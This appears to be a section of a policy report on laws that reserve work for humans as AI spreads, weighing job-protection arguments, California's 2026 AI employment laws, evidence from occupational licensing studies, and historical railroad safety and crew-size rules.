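Someone who has spent years qualifying for a job has relied on the rules that made the qualification worth having. Pasquale and Vaheesan, in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 2)*, compare such workers with foreign investors, who under some treaties can recover their losses when a new regulation defeats their expectations. They ask why workers shouldn't have the same right when deregulation defeats theirs. The comparison is fair, but investors usually get money rather than a veto over the new rule, so the comparison supports compensating displaced workers at least as well as it supports keeping machines out.

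A second moral argument concerns bargaining power. An employer who could replace staff with AI can threaten to do so in pay talks, even if it never does. A rule against replacement removes that threat, and a count of jobs saved would not include this benefit.

The third argument is about who decides whether to adopt AI. California State University signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI in 2025 to provide ChatGPT to its staff and students. An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a state senator's complaint that this happened "without faculty consent". A duty to negotiate with staff would address that complaint more directly than a ban. Existing labour law may already impose a similar duty. According to Local News Matters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026), the faculty union filed unfair labour practice charges against the Sacramento campus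 over what it called efforts to replace some faculty work.

### When automation runs too fast

The economic case for protecting jobs rests on efficiency rather than sympathy for workers. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) showed that firms can automate faster than is efficient when displaced workers are slow to find new work and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime.

Suppose automating a job costs a worker $10,000 this year and, to set fairness aside, brings the same worker $11,000 next year. A worker who can borrow at 5% interest takes out $10,000, repays $10,500 and ends up $500 ahead. A worker who can't borrow may have to miss rent payments, and might need $13,000 next year to make up for the loss. The firm uses the 5% rate to weigh present costs against future gains, so it automates in both cases.

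Beraja and Zorzi proved that in such an economy a tax on automation, combined with measures that affect how workers move between jobs, can make displaced workers better off and nobody worse off. They then fitted a fuller model to US data. Without intervention, automation got halfway to its final level in 16 years, and the best policy stretched this to 22. The tax started at about 5%, rose to 7% over a decade and fell to roughly zero by year 25. In this version some people did lose:

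| Group | Change in welfare, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| New generations | −0.08% |
| Society overall | +0.20% |

AI may spread much faster than that. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, considers what happens when displaced workers have to compete for a limited number of retraining places. The number who finish retraining each year is

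M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of displaced workers in the queue, Z is the most the system can retrain in a year, and ρ is the rate at which each worker would finish if there were no queue. Take a system that can retrain at most 100,000 people a year, in which a worker would need one year on average without a queue. A steady queue of 50,000 raises that to about 1.3 years, and one of 200,000 raises it to 2.3.

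The longer displaced workers wait for new work, the more of them give up and leave the labour force. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, the share who leave for good rises from 8% to 26% if adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6 to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level, even though the same jobs are automated. Firms have no reason to consider how their layoffs lengthen the wait for other displaced workers. At the peak of the slower transition, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

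These losses can still be worth bearing. In the same scenario, the faster transition is better overall if AI eventually raises labour productivity by more than 7.2%. With the most retraining capacity that Levy Yeyati considers, the threshold is only 3.4%, so expanding retraining can partly substitute for slowing AI down.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds that firms automate more than they would if they decided together. A firm that lays people off keeps the savings on wages, but every firm loses sales when those workers spend less. The basic version of the model assumes that none of the extra profits are spent, and its extensions relax this assumption.

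Economists have therefore given respectable reasons to slow automation. But the policy in Beraja and Zorzi's model is a tax that phases out as workers find new jobs. It doesn't reserve any occupation for humans, and nothing in the model supports a permanent restriction.

### Licensing as a labour standard

Law and political economy, a school of legal thought concerned with how law distributes power in markets, offers a more permanent defence. Pasquale and Vaheesan argue that the state already constructs markets by creating property, enforcing contracts and chartering companies. A licence is another such rule, like a patent, so there is no natural market for it to distort.

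Some defenders of licensing say it should be judged as both consumer protection and a way to stabilise the labour market. They count higher wages, stable employment and less concentrated private power among its benefits. In 2014, Federal Trade Commission officials told a Chicago alderman in a letter that only consumer protection could justify rules on ride-hailing apps. These defenders object to the letter because they think an elected government may pursue other goals as well.

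This changes how to assess the earlier example, in which reserving a task for 10,000 workers gained them $50 million and cost buyers $60 million. On the capture view, the $50 million explains why the law exists, while on the labour-standard view it also helps justify the law. The law is still a net loss unless a dollar matters at least 1.2 times as much to the workers as to the buyers. That may be true if the workers are home care aides with wealthy clients, but it is hard to believe if they are dentists, who earn more than most of their patients.

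Calling a rule a labour standard also doesn't show that it is good. A minimum wage covers almost everyone with a job, but a licence helps only those who hold it. People it shuts out have to look for work elsewhere, where they may push wages down. Pasquale and Vaheesan concede that some requirements may hurt marginalised groups and have regressive effects, and call for addressing this.

The objection about outsiders is weaker against a rule that only requires a human to do the job. Any qualified person, including someone unemployed today, can apply for a teaching job that the law reserves for humans. The rule instead hurts students who would have taken a cheaper course, taxpayers, and people who would have found jobs that the savings would have funded. In Beraja and Zorzi's results, the losses to new generations are small, but those people have no union and can't yet vote.

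### What openly protective laws look like

In 2026, California enacted four laws whose backers spoke openly about protecting workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2148 in June, SB 928 in August, and SB 951 and SB 947 on September 30. The bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces their texts, including *SB 928* (2026), *AB 2148* (2026) and *SB 947* (2026).

| Law | Operative terms | What employers can still do |
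|---|---|---|
| SB 928 | The instructor of record for a Cal State course "shall be a person" who meets the university's rules for faculty | Give faculty AI tools, or employ fewer of them |
| AB 2148 | Public school employees and contractors "mean a natural person" | Buy teaching software |
| SB 951 | Layoff notices must list "the job functions" that AI will automate | Go ahead with the layoffs |
| SB 947 | Employers "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone | Rely mainly on the system if a human corroborates the decision |

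SB 928 and AB 2148 contain no finding that AI teaches badly and no test that an AI teacher could pass. A safety law should have both, but a law meant to keep people employed doesn't need them. The teachers' union CFT, which sponsored AB 2148, wanted to guarantee in-person education "whatever technological progress may be made".

The backers gave saving jobs as a reason, along with arguments about quality, but neither text mentions it. In Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, the president of the faculty union says that SB 928 will help "protect faculty jobs" and preserve academic integrity.

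The protection is also limited. SB 928 reserves the post of instructor but doesn't fix the number of posts, so one lecturer with AI marking software could take over several colleagues' classes. AB 2148 was originally much broader and would have barred schools from requiring staff to use education technology. Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that legislators narrowed it because of concerns about how it would work in practice.

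SB 951 also became narrower before it passed. Earlier versions would have given workers 90 days' notice, a right to bid first for other jobs with the same employer, and protection from dismissal without good cause during the notice period, according to CalMatters' record of the bill. The final law adds details about AI to the 60-day notices that California already required for layoffs of 50 or more people at larger workplaces. It doesn't cover a firm that stops hiring without laying anyone off, though the state's employment department must report on AI and hiring by 2028.

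A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2026 would require employers to report each year on jobs that AI eliminated, vacancies they left unfilled because of it, and jobs it created, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

SB 947 protects workers from careless dismissal but still lets an employer replace them with AI. The human reviewer may rely on the same data that the system used. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a union can waive the law in a contract that protects its members in other ways. That waiver suits a rule about bargaining power, because a union may get something its members value more in exchange. It would make no sense in a rule about truck brakes, which also protects other drivers, who take no part in the negotiations.

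### Paying workers instead

Governments can also help displaced workers without restricting AI. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). The Teamsters support the bill (Senator Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026) and also campaign for human drivers in trucks.

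Senator Ron Wyden proposed the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks. People displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. A separate allowance would cover jobseekers outside the normal system, such as gig workers.

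Such payments avoid some of the waste of a reserved task. If the government in the earlier example raised $50 million in tax and paid it to the 10,000 workers, they would gain as much as they would from the restriction, and buyers would keep the services it would have eliminated. The costs of taxation would use up some of the $10 million saved. Workers can also keep receiving payments after moving to a new occupation.

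But they are expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculated that to match what their tax achieves, wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average worker whose job is automated. In total, the supplements would cost orders of magnitude more than the US budgets for its existing scheme for workers displaced by trade. Workers have reason to doubt the money will come. Blake reported that Wyden's bill faced long odds because Democrats lacked a Senate majority, while SB 928 and AB 2148 became law without any appropriation. Benefits also don't give workers a say in how their workplace uses AI.

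### Why backers may still argue from safety

Saying openly that a law protects jobs carries a legal risk, because US federal appeals courts disagree about whether shielding an occupation from competition is, by itself, a legitimate reason for a law. When Missouri defended its rule for hair braiders, it could at least offer a health purpose, which a law meant only to protect jobs would lack. SB 928 and AB 2148 are probably safer than most job protection laws because they mainly concern whom public institutions employ, whereas a ban on selling AI therapy restricts private businesses, which can sue.

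Governors can also block employment bills, as Newsom did in 2025 when he vetoed SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947. The sponsor then redrafted it to meet Newsom's objections, which included "unfocused notification" requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. Although SB 947 is an employment bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 947* (2026), also warns of danger, calling it potentially "hazardous" to let automated systems make life-changing decisions without proper oversight. Newsom's "AI safety framework" also included SB 951.

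However, legislators don't always need a safety argument. SB 928 passed its final Assembly vote 74–0, and AB 2148 passed the Senate 37–0. Both were easy to support. Cal State took no position on SB 928, and KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty. SB 951 and SB 947, which put duties on private employers, met more opposition in the Assembly, passing 56–15 and 53–14. The faculty union had donated at least $3.4 million to candidates for state office since 2020, so an openly stated purpose doesn't rule out capture.

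Voters sympathise with workers too. Blake cites an October 2026 poll in which nearly 80% of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important. But the question didn't include a price for that protection, and people who would pay more for freight to prevent crashes may not pay more to save a driver's job.

Workers who rely on the safety argument can lose it as the technology improves. If self-driving trucks come to crash less often than human drivers, a union that has argued only from safety will have no argument left, even though its members will need their wages as much as before.

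## Does limiting who may do a job make the work safer?

Anyone who defends a restriction on AI as a safety measure assumes that limiting who may do a job makes the work safer. Most of the evidence comes from occupational licensing, because US states license many of the same jobs differently and researchers can compare the results. They have found fairly consistently that licences raise pay, but only some have made the work safer.

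### Pay, employment and the cost of entry

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites studies from 2010 and 2013 in which the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that licence holders earn 11 to 18% more than their unlicensed counterparts. Some of this gap may exist because people who complete the long training for a licence would have earned more anyway.

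*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) reduces this problem by comparing whole occupations across states. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, but Wisconsin doesn't. The paper uses national survey data collected since 2015 to estimate what happens when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody. Average wages rise by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but employment falls by 29%, which together imply about 27% fewer hours of the service.

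Kleiner and Soltas also estimated that licensing destroys about 12% of the value that workers and customers together get from an occupation. Workers bear about 70% of this loss because their higher pay makes up for only about 60% of what the required training costs them. Existing workers whom the law exempts from the training get the higher pay without that cost, so they have a reason to support licensing even if it makes the next generation of workers worse off.

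Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which suggests that they saw some improvement, but the extra amount they would pay offset only 80% of the price increase. The method assumes that customers judge the value of training correctly and that nobody else is affected, so it can't detect dangers that customers overlook or that fall on bystanders.

### How better work can leave more people harmed

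A licence can improve the work and still increase total harm if it makes the service scarcer. Suppose 1,000 people need a service, unlicensed providers injure 4% of their clients, and 10% of people who go without the service come to harm. If all 1,000 use unlicensed providers, 40 people are harmed.

Suppose a licence halves the injury rate from 4% to 2% but reduces the amount of service by 27%. Of 1,000 people who would have been served before, 730 still are, and about 15 of them are injured. Of the 270 who go without, 27 come to harm. The total is 42, slightly more than the 40 before the licence.

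In general, a licence reduces total harm only if

(1 − s)h₁ + sg < h₀

where h₀ and h₁ are the injury rates before and after the licence, s is the share of clients who lose the service, and g is the rate of harm among people who go without. In the example, g would have to be below about 9.4%. A study that looks only at people who got the service will miss this effect.

### Studies that found little or no gain in quality

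The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) cites a Mercatus Center review of 19 studies. Both are market-oriented research institutes. Three studies found that licensing improved outcomes for consumers, four found that it made them worse, and the other 12 had unclear, mixed or neutral results. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and a neutral result may only mean that a study was too small to detect a benefit.

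*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000), one of the better-known studies, compared the dental health of new Air Force recruits from different states. It ranked states by how many candidates passed the dental exam and whether the state accepted dentists licensed elsewhere, according to *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), a summary of an earlier version by NBER, the US economics research organisation. Recruits from strict states had no better teeth than recruits from other states. Moving from the least to the most restrictive rules raised prices by 14 to 16%, and dentists in strict states earned 10% more.

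This study partly captures the effect of scarcity, because it measured the teeth of all recruits, including any who had rarely seen a dentist. But it compared strict licensing with looser licensing, so it can't show what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry. It may also miss harm from poor treatment that appears only later in life, because recruits are young.

Tests for teachers had a similar result. Angrist and Guryan's *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?* reports that 41 states tested prospective teachers by 1999. The tests raised teachers' pay by 3 to 5% but had no observable effect on their quality, according to NBER's *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality*. Angrist and Guryan judged quality by teachers' educational background, which is an imperfect guide to how much their pupils learn. A test keeps out people who fail it, but it may also deter capable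 people who have other job offers.

The Archbridge Institute, which favours lighter licensing, studied what happened when states made an existing teaching test harder. Fewer people trained as teachers, fewer got licences, and states reported more shortages. The study found little evidence that pupils did better.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato et al., 2020) uses data from an online platform for home services such as plumbing and electrical work. Customers cared much more about reviews and prices than about whether someone had a licence. Where licensing was stricter, competition was lower and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. Their ratings are a good measure of punctuality and finish, but a customer may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring later starts a fire.

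Researchers have also studied rules about what licensed workers may do. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that barring them from prescribing controlled drugs was associated with higher prices for children's check-ups but not with infant deaths, according to Anderson and colleagues. Infant deaths are a crude measure, since few depend on who can prescribe a controlled drug. Markowitz and colleagues found in 2017 that requiring nurse midwives to be supervised by a doctor had no effect on birth weight, length of pregnancy or birth injuries, though it made caesareans more likely.

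### The first licences for midwives

The strongest evidence that licensing can save lives comes from early 20th-century midwifery. Most American women then gave birth at home with either a doctor or a midwife, and in many states anyone could work as a midwife. Anderson and colleagues studied the period from 1900 to 1940, when many states began requiring midwives to have a licence. They compared changes in maternal deaths in those states with changes elsewhere. For 18 states, they had data from both before and after the new law.

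About 650 mothers died for every 100,000 births, and licensing midwives reduced this rate by 7 to 8%. The reduction among midwives' own clients was probably larger. It would be about 18% if midwives attended 40% of births and the laws didn't change that share.

Several checks suggest that the licences caused the decline:

- Maternal deaths weren't already falling faster in states that were about to introduce a licence.
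- Deaths from tetanus, and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, didn't fall with licensing, though a general improvement in hygiene should have reduced them.
- Deaths from causes that doctors sometimes recorded to hide a maternal death didn't rise.

The requirements were often modest. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Midwives learned to keep clean, recognise danger signs and call a doctor in time. Much of this training aimed to prevent childbed fever, an infection that attendants could spread with their hands and that caused 38% of maternal deaths. Licensing reduced deaths from it by about 8%.

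Even the least demanding midwifery laws reduced maternal deaths by about 5%. The estimated reduction was larger where midwives had to graduate from a midwifery school, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the schooling made a difference. Strict enforcement may have helped, because deaths fell by about 9% in towns and cities, where officials reportedly enforced the laws more strictly. The reduction in the countryside was smaller and could have been due to chance.

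The licences don't seem to have made professional midwives scarcer, since census records show no clear change in their number. But the records leave out many untrained neighbours and relatives who helped at births. In terms of the formula above, injuries fell while the share of women who lost the service may have stayed close to zero.

The campaign for these laws was partly self-interested. Doctors, who competed with midwives, blamed them for childbed fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that more mothers died under the care of doctors than under trained midwives. Doctors may have attended more difficult births, but they also used forceps too often and carried infections from other patients. The licence still saved lives, although many of its supporters were at least partly wrong about why mothers were dying.

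A licence can also let people into a market. Kiser (2024) studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30% when states began to license midwives who weren't nurses. Kiser found little evidence that the change affected the health of mothers or infants.

### Nurse practitioners and physicians

*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compares nurse practitioners and physicians, two professions that do some of the same work after very different training. In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, allowed nurse practitioners to work without a physician's supervision. The study examined 1.1 million visits to the agency's emergency departments.

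Nurse practitioners tend to get healthier patients, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The study instead compared patients who came to the same department at similar times, when different numbers of nurse practitioners happened to be on duty. A patient was more likely to see a nurse practitioner when more of them were on duty, for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

On average, seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a physician lengthened the visit by 11%, raised its cost by 7%, and increased preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days by 20%. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant. Nurse practitioners earn half as much as physicians, but Chan and Chen calculated that giving them a quarter of emergency patients would still cost the agency an extra $129 million a year. Giving them the simplest quarter would cost about a fifth of that.

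The American Medical Association's article *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* presents the study as new evidence on independent practice by nurse practitioners, which it calls one of the most "vexing" issues for physicians. The results suggest that a physician's training, or the selection of people who become physicians, helps in complicated cases. But in 38% of randomly chosen pairs of a nurse practitioner and a physician, the nurse practitioner did better. Within each profession, the difference in yearly spending between providers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity was about three times the average difference between the professions.

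A professional title is therefore a rough guide to how well someone works. The study also doesn't test a licensing rule. Nurse practitioners are licensed too, and Chan and Chen didn't measure what would happen to patients who had to wait longer, or went home untreated, because only physicians could see them.

### When a licence improves safety

The midwifery laws differed from the less successful rules in several ways that could explain their results:

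| Rule | Worst likely harm | Can buyers judge quality? | What the rule did | First minimum? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwife licences | Death of the mother | Hardly | Taught hygiene and danger signs | Yes | 7–8% fewer maternal deaths |
| Strict dental licensing | Lasting damage to teeth | Partly | Failed more candidates, admitted fewer outsiders | No | Dental health no better |
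| Teacher tests | Poorer education | Partly | Added a test | No | No observable gain in quality |
| Strict licensing of home services | Fire or flood | Partly, from reviews | Varied by trade and state | Usually not | Customers no more satisfied |
| Limits on nurse practitioners' prescribing | Harm from lack of treatment or wrong drugs | Hardly | Barred the whole profession from a task | No | No change in infant deaths |

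A rule can prevent more harm in riskier work. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing does more to raise customers' willingness to pay in occupations that many states license. They extrapolated from this pattern to estimate an average increase of 50% in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, and none in occupations that no state licenses. An increase of 50% would be enough to make licensing worthwhile, but comparing states can't directly measure the effect of a licence that they all require.

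Among licensed jobs, customers tend to value a licence most where errors are serious, tasks are complex and workers have close contact with customers. Carollo and colleagues found that these three features explain about 30% of the variation between occupations in Kleiner and Soltas's estimates. Complexity matters because outsiders find complex work hard to judge. In the early 20th century, mothers increasingly chose doctors over midwives because they thought doctors were more competent, but death rates suggest that many made the wrong choice.

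The requirement also has to test or teach something that prevents the harm. Wisconsin's exam asked midwives how they could tell whether a baby was in a normal position, which a midwife needs to know to get help in time. Rejecting a dentist because their licence is from another state doesn't test skill, and neither does barring all nurse practitioners from a task, however skilled they are.

Setting a first minimum standard probably improves safety more than raising an existing one, because it removes the most dangerous practice. Someone who has never heard of antiseptics can improve a great deal in a few lessons, whereas raising the pass mark on an established exam mostly excludes people who nearly meet the new standard. Anderson and colleagues note that earlier studies of small changes to existing licensing requirements generally found little effect on health.

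Some evidence does suggest that limiting who may do a job can make the work safer. In 2005, Law and Kim compared states' death rates in the early 20th century with the strictness of their licensing rules for physicians. States with stricter rules had lower death rates from appendicitis and childbirth. The data covered only three years for appendicitis and two for maternal deaths, so other changes in those states might explain the results. Medical training was often poor at the time, so raising the very low standard may have had much the same effect as setting one for the first time.

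These studies can't show which condition matters most, because the midwifery laws met all of them. The laws also date from a time when basic hygiene could prevent many deaths. The evidence supports a cheap, relevant minimum requirement for dangerous work, but it is too limited to predict how much harm a new licence would prevent.

### Why licences spread to safer jobs

States license many jobs that aren't dangerous, even if licensing works best in those that are. Carollo and colleagues found that licensed occupations employed about 6% of US workers in 1950 and more than 20% by 2020. As licensing spread, it reached jobs where the case for protecting customers was weaker. Every state now licenses barbers, though their work is less risky and less complex than average.

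Competition explains part of this spread. Between 1870 and 1940, states were more likely to regulate an occupation when more immigrants were likely to enter it. Many early laws also required US citizenship, which has nothing to do with skill. Professional associations explain more of it. The 2026 revision of Carollo and colleagues' study raises the associations' estimated effect from about 15 percentage points to more than 20.

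Danger to the public and a profession's self-interest can both lead to licensing. A licence keeps rivals out, and it also benefits the profession if customers trust licensed workers more and will pay more for them. The profession may therefore find a licence easiest to win where the public has something to fear, even if no consumer group asks for one. This is consistent with Law and Kim's support for the public-interest view of early licensing. But the profession can then push the requirements beyond what helps the public.

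Carollo and colleagues found that states had permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the policies regulating occupations in the data, and many of those repeals, such as for horseshoers and watchmakers, came after the occupation had almost disappeared. More than half of the milder policies, which only protected a job title or required workers to register, eventually became full licensing requirements. If restrictions on AI follow the same pattern, they will probably outlast the dangers that justified them unless legislators write an exit condition into the original law.

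### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel in the history of midwifery to a law that reserves a task for humans is the abolition of midwifery that some doctors wanted. The licences that states introduced resemble a rule that lets an AI system offer a service once it meets a basic standard. Their success supports setting such a standard, but not banning AI systems from the task.

The formula for total harm also applies to a ban on AI. Here h₀ is the share of users whom the AI harms, h₁ is the share of clients whom a human professional harms, and s is the share of the AI's users who would go without help under a ban. Suppose professionals harm 2% of clients, going without help harms 10% of people, and half of the AI's users would go without help. A ban then reduces harm only if the AI harms more than 6% of its users, three times the professionals' rate. AI is often cheap and available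 at any hour, so s could be large. The licensing studies can't supply these figures for AI because they compare human workers with each other.

Chan and Chen's study comes closest to a comparison of humans with AI, because it compares two very different kinds of provider. The nurse practitioners saw healthier patients, and without an adjustment for this, they would have appeared to do better than physicians on costs and preventable hospital stays. An unadjusted comparison would also unfairly favor an AI system that answers routine questions and refers difficult cases to a professional.

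Exams may also be less informative about AI than about people. A person who can answer the hard questions in a medical exam can usually answer the easy ones too, but an AI system may pass the exam and still make a mistake that no doctor would make. Regulators would have to test it on the kinds of cases it will handle, including easy ones.

Regulators can judge an AI system's safety from its results on a scale that was never possible with people. Licensed midwives in the southern states attended four or five births a year. At the death rate of the time, a midwife who attended five would lose a mother about once in 31 years. States couldn't tell from her record whether she was dangerous, so they had to rely on training and exams. If a single AI system advised on 100,000 births with the same average risk, about 650 mothers would die, and regulators could easily detect a death rate even 20% above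 average.

This is a reason to prefer a performance standard to credentials. But regulators need access to the results, which the developer may control. A new version of the software may also behave differently, so the old version's good record isn't enough to show that the new one is safe.

Software also distributes risk differently from human practitioners. Suppose 10,000 therapists see 100 clients each, and each therapist has a 1% chance of being dangerous. On average, 10,000 of the million clients will have a dangerous therapist, and the number will almost certainly be between 7,000 and 13,000. If one AI system with a 1% chance of a dangerous fault serves all million clients, the average number exposed is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that no one is exposed and a 1% chance that everyone is.

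Licensing studies measure average harm, so they can't show how much a society should give up to avoid the risk of one software fault harming many people at once. That risk is a good reason to test software before release, introduce it gradually and let regulators withdraw a faulty version. A developer can also correct a fault everywhere at once, which a licensing board can't do with 10,000 therapists. Having people do some of the work would also limit the damage, because different people make different mistakes, but this would help less if they all relied on the same AI system for advice.

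When a law requires a licensed person to supervise AI, the licence should test the skill that supervision needs. Applicants for a US commercial driver's licence must pass a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, as Kleiner and Soltas describe. Passing these shows that someone is fit to drive a truck, but not that they can watch an automated system for hours and take over in time when it fails.

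## Did past limits on technology match the dangers they cited?

Licensing studies compare people with other people, so they can't show how well governments judge the dangers of a machine. Older restrictions on technology are better evidence. For each of the six cases below, we ask what danger supporters cited, who asked for the rule, whether the rule matched the danger, and what happened when officials relaxed it or refused to.

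### Automatic couplers on American trains

Most American freight cars in the 1880s had link-and-pin couplers. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Men who mistimed this lost fingers or hands, or were killed. In the year to June 1893, coupling accidents killed about 430 railroad employees and injured about 11,000, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that collected the railroads' accident reports.

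Eli Janney had already patented a safer, automatic coupler in 1873, and the railroads' own car builders adopted the design as a standard in 1887. But cars travelled over many companies' lines, so a company that paid for new couplers gained little while other companies' cars still had old ones. Railroads also paid little for injuries, because courts usually held that workers who took dangerous jobs had accepted the risks.

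The railroad unions campaigned for a federal law, as did Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and former railroad commissioner who had no railroad job to protect. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required couplers that joined on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. It also required enough power brakes on each train for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen, who until then had run along the roofs of moving cars to turn the hand brakes.

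The final deadline was August 1900. In the year to June 1901, coupling killed about 200 employees and injured fewer than 3,000, although the railroads employed about a fifth more people than in 1893. Deaths per employee had fallen by roughly 60% and injuries by roughly 80%. Some of this decline would have happened without the law, since railroads were already converting their cars, and 1893 was a somewhat worse year than those just before it. But the couplers did work, because men no longer had to stand between the cars, where they could be crushed.

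The unions had an interest in the law because their members were losing hands, but the law didn't protect jobs. Power brakes reduced the need for brakemen, so the unions were backing equipment that could eliminate some of their members' jobs.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Railroad unions also supported full-crew laws, which set a minimum number of workers on each train. In 1907, Arkansas required freight trains of more than 25 cars to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. The U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the law in 1968, noted that Arkansas had passed it along with headlight standards and other safety rules.

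The law applied only to railroads with more than 50 miles of line. It exempted all 17 railroads that operated only within Arkansas but covered 10 of the 11 that crossed the state's borders. At least one short line ran its trains at no more than 35 miles per hour, compared with 65 or 75 on longer lines, so the exemption may have reflected lower risk. It may also have reflected the influence of local companies.

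A fireman's main job was to feed the furnace of a steam locomotive. Diesel locomotives have no furnace, but firemen still rode on them. When railroads tried to cut crews, the unions proposed in September 1960 to keep firemen and extend their use, according to the federal court opinion *225 F. Supp. 11*. The unions argued that firemen watched the track, passed signals, made repairs and could take over if the engineer collapsed.

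A presidential commission studied the dispute for more than a year. Time's *Railroads* reported that the railroad and union members were so busy attacking each other that five members from outside the industry wrote almost all of the report. In February 1962 they recommended gradually eliminating more than 40,000 firemen's jobs. The union members filed dissents or separate statements, and the railroad members reluctantly accepted most of the recommendations, according to Presidential Emergency Board No. 154, which reviewed the dispute the following year.

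Negotiations failed again, so in 1963 Congress imposed arbitration for the first time in peacetime. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963), the arbitrators decided to eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs, with both union representatives dissenting. The unions could choose which jobs to keep, on grounds of safety or workload.

The arbitrators rejected the charge that firemen did no useful work, but found that other crew members could usually do that work, since a brakeman already rode in the cab of most freight trains and could watch the track. They made an exception for yard engines without a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the engineer becomes incapacitated. This exception matched the danger closely because it required a person only where the control was missing or broken.

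Accidents rose from 1964 to 1966, while railroads were cutting crews. But they had also been rising before the cuts, and a trial court called it "pure speculation" to blame crew size. The Supreme Court found the evidence inconclusive and left the decision to legislatures. Arkansas voters had rejected repeal of the state's crew-size law by a wide margin in 1958.

In 1970 the union tried to restore many of the 18,000 jobs the railroads had cut. It presented statistical evidence linking accidents to the loss of firemen, but the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 177* (1970) found this evidence insufficient. The railroads estimated that restoring all 18,000 jobs would cost $233 million a year. If preventing a death was worth $1 million, or more than $8 million in today's money, the extra firemen would have had to prevent 233 deaths a year, or an equivalent number of injuries, to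 justify that cost.

The board proposed to protect existing firemen's jobs but train no new firemen, so that the post would disappear as they left. It also asked the union to stop opposing the repeal of state full-crew laws. According to an opinion by federal judge Don J. Young, those laws had led one railroad to carry firemen from Ohio to a point just inside Michigan, which had no such law. The fireman then waited for a train back or returned to the yard office, even though the danger was the same on both sides of the border.

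### The two-person crew rule of 2024

The average train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Regulators took more interest in crew size after July 2013, when a runaway oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed to the accident.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had also tried to override state crew laws without a safety justification. The FRA issued its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* in 2024.

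The rule generally requires two crew members, but smaller railroads can keep their established one-person operations. They can also start new ones that carry no hazardous cargo, after notifying the agency and adopting certain safety measures. Before using one-person crews, the largest railroads must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. A federal appeals court upheld the rule by two votes to one in August 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, so it remains in force.

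The FRA cited longer trains, some nearly three miles long, and a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022. The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, objected that the agency had not connected these accidents to crew size. One-person crews can hardly explain much of the rise, because the largest railroads still run all their mainline trains with at least two crew members.

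The agency had better evidence about what a second person does. It listed eight safety functions that a conductor performs and the automatic braking system on many US lines does not. A former engineer testified that when a child on the track didn't respond to the horn or the bell, the conductor ran out onto the front of the engine and waved the child away. Such stories show that a second person sometimes saves a life, but not how often, or whether a cheaper measure would save as many.

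The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that its rule on train crew size would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate left out wages because the largest railroads already use two-person crews. The railroads replied that the main cost would be the savings they could have made by switching to one-person crews. The court called this speculation, since they can apply for permission to switch.

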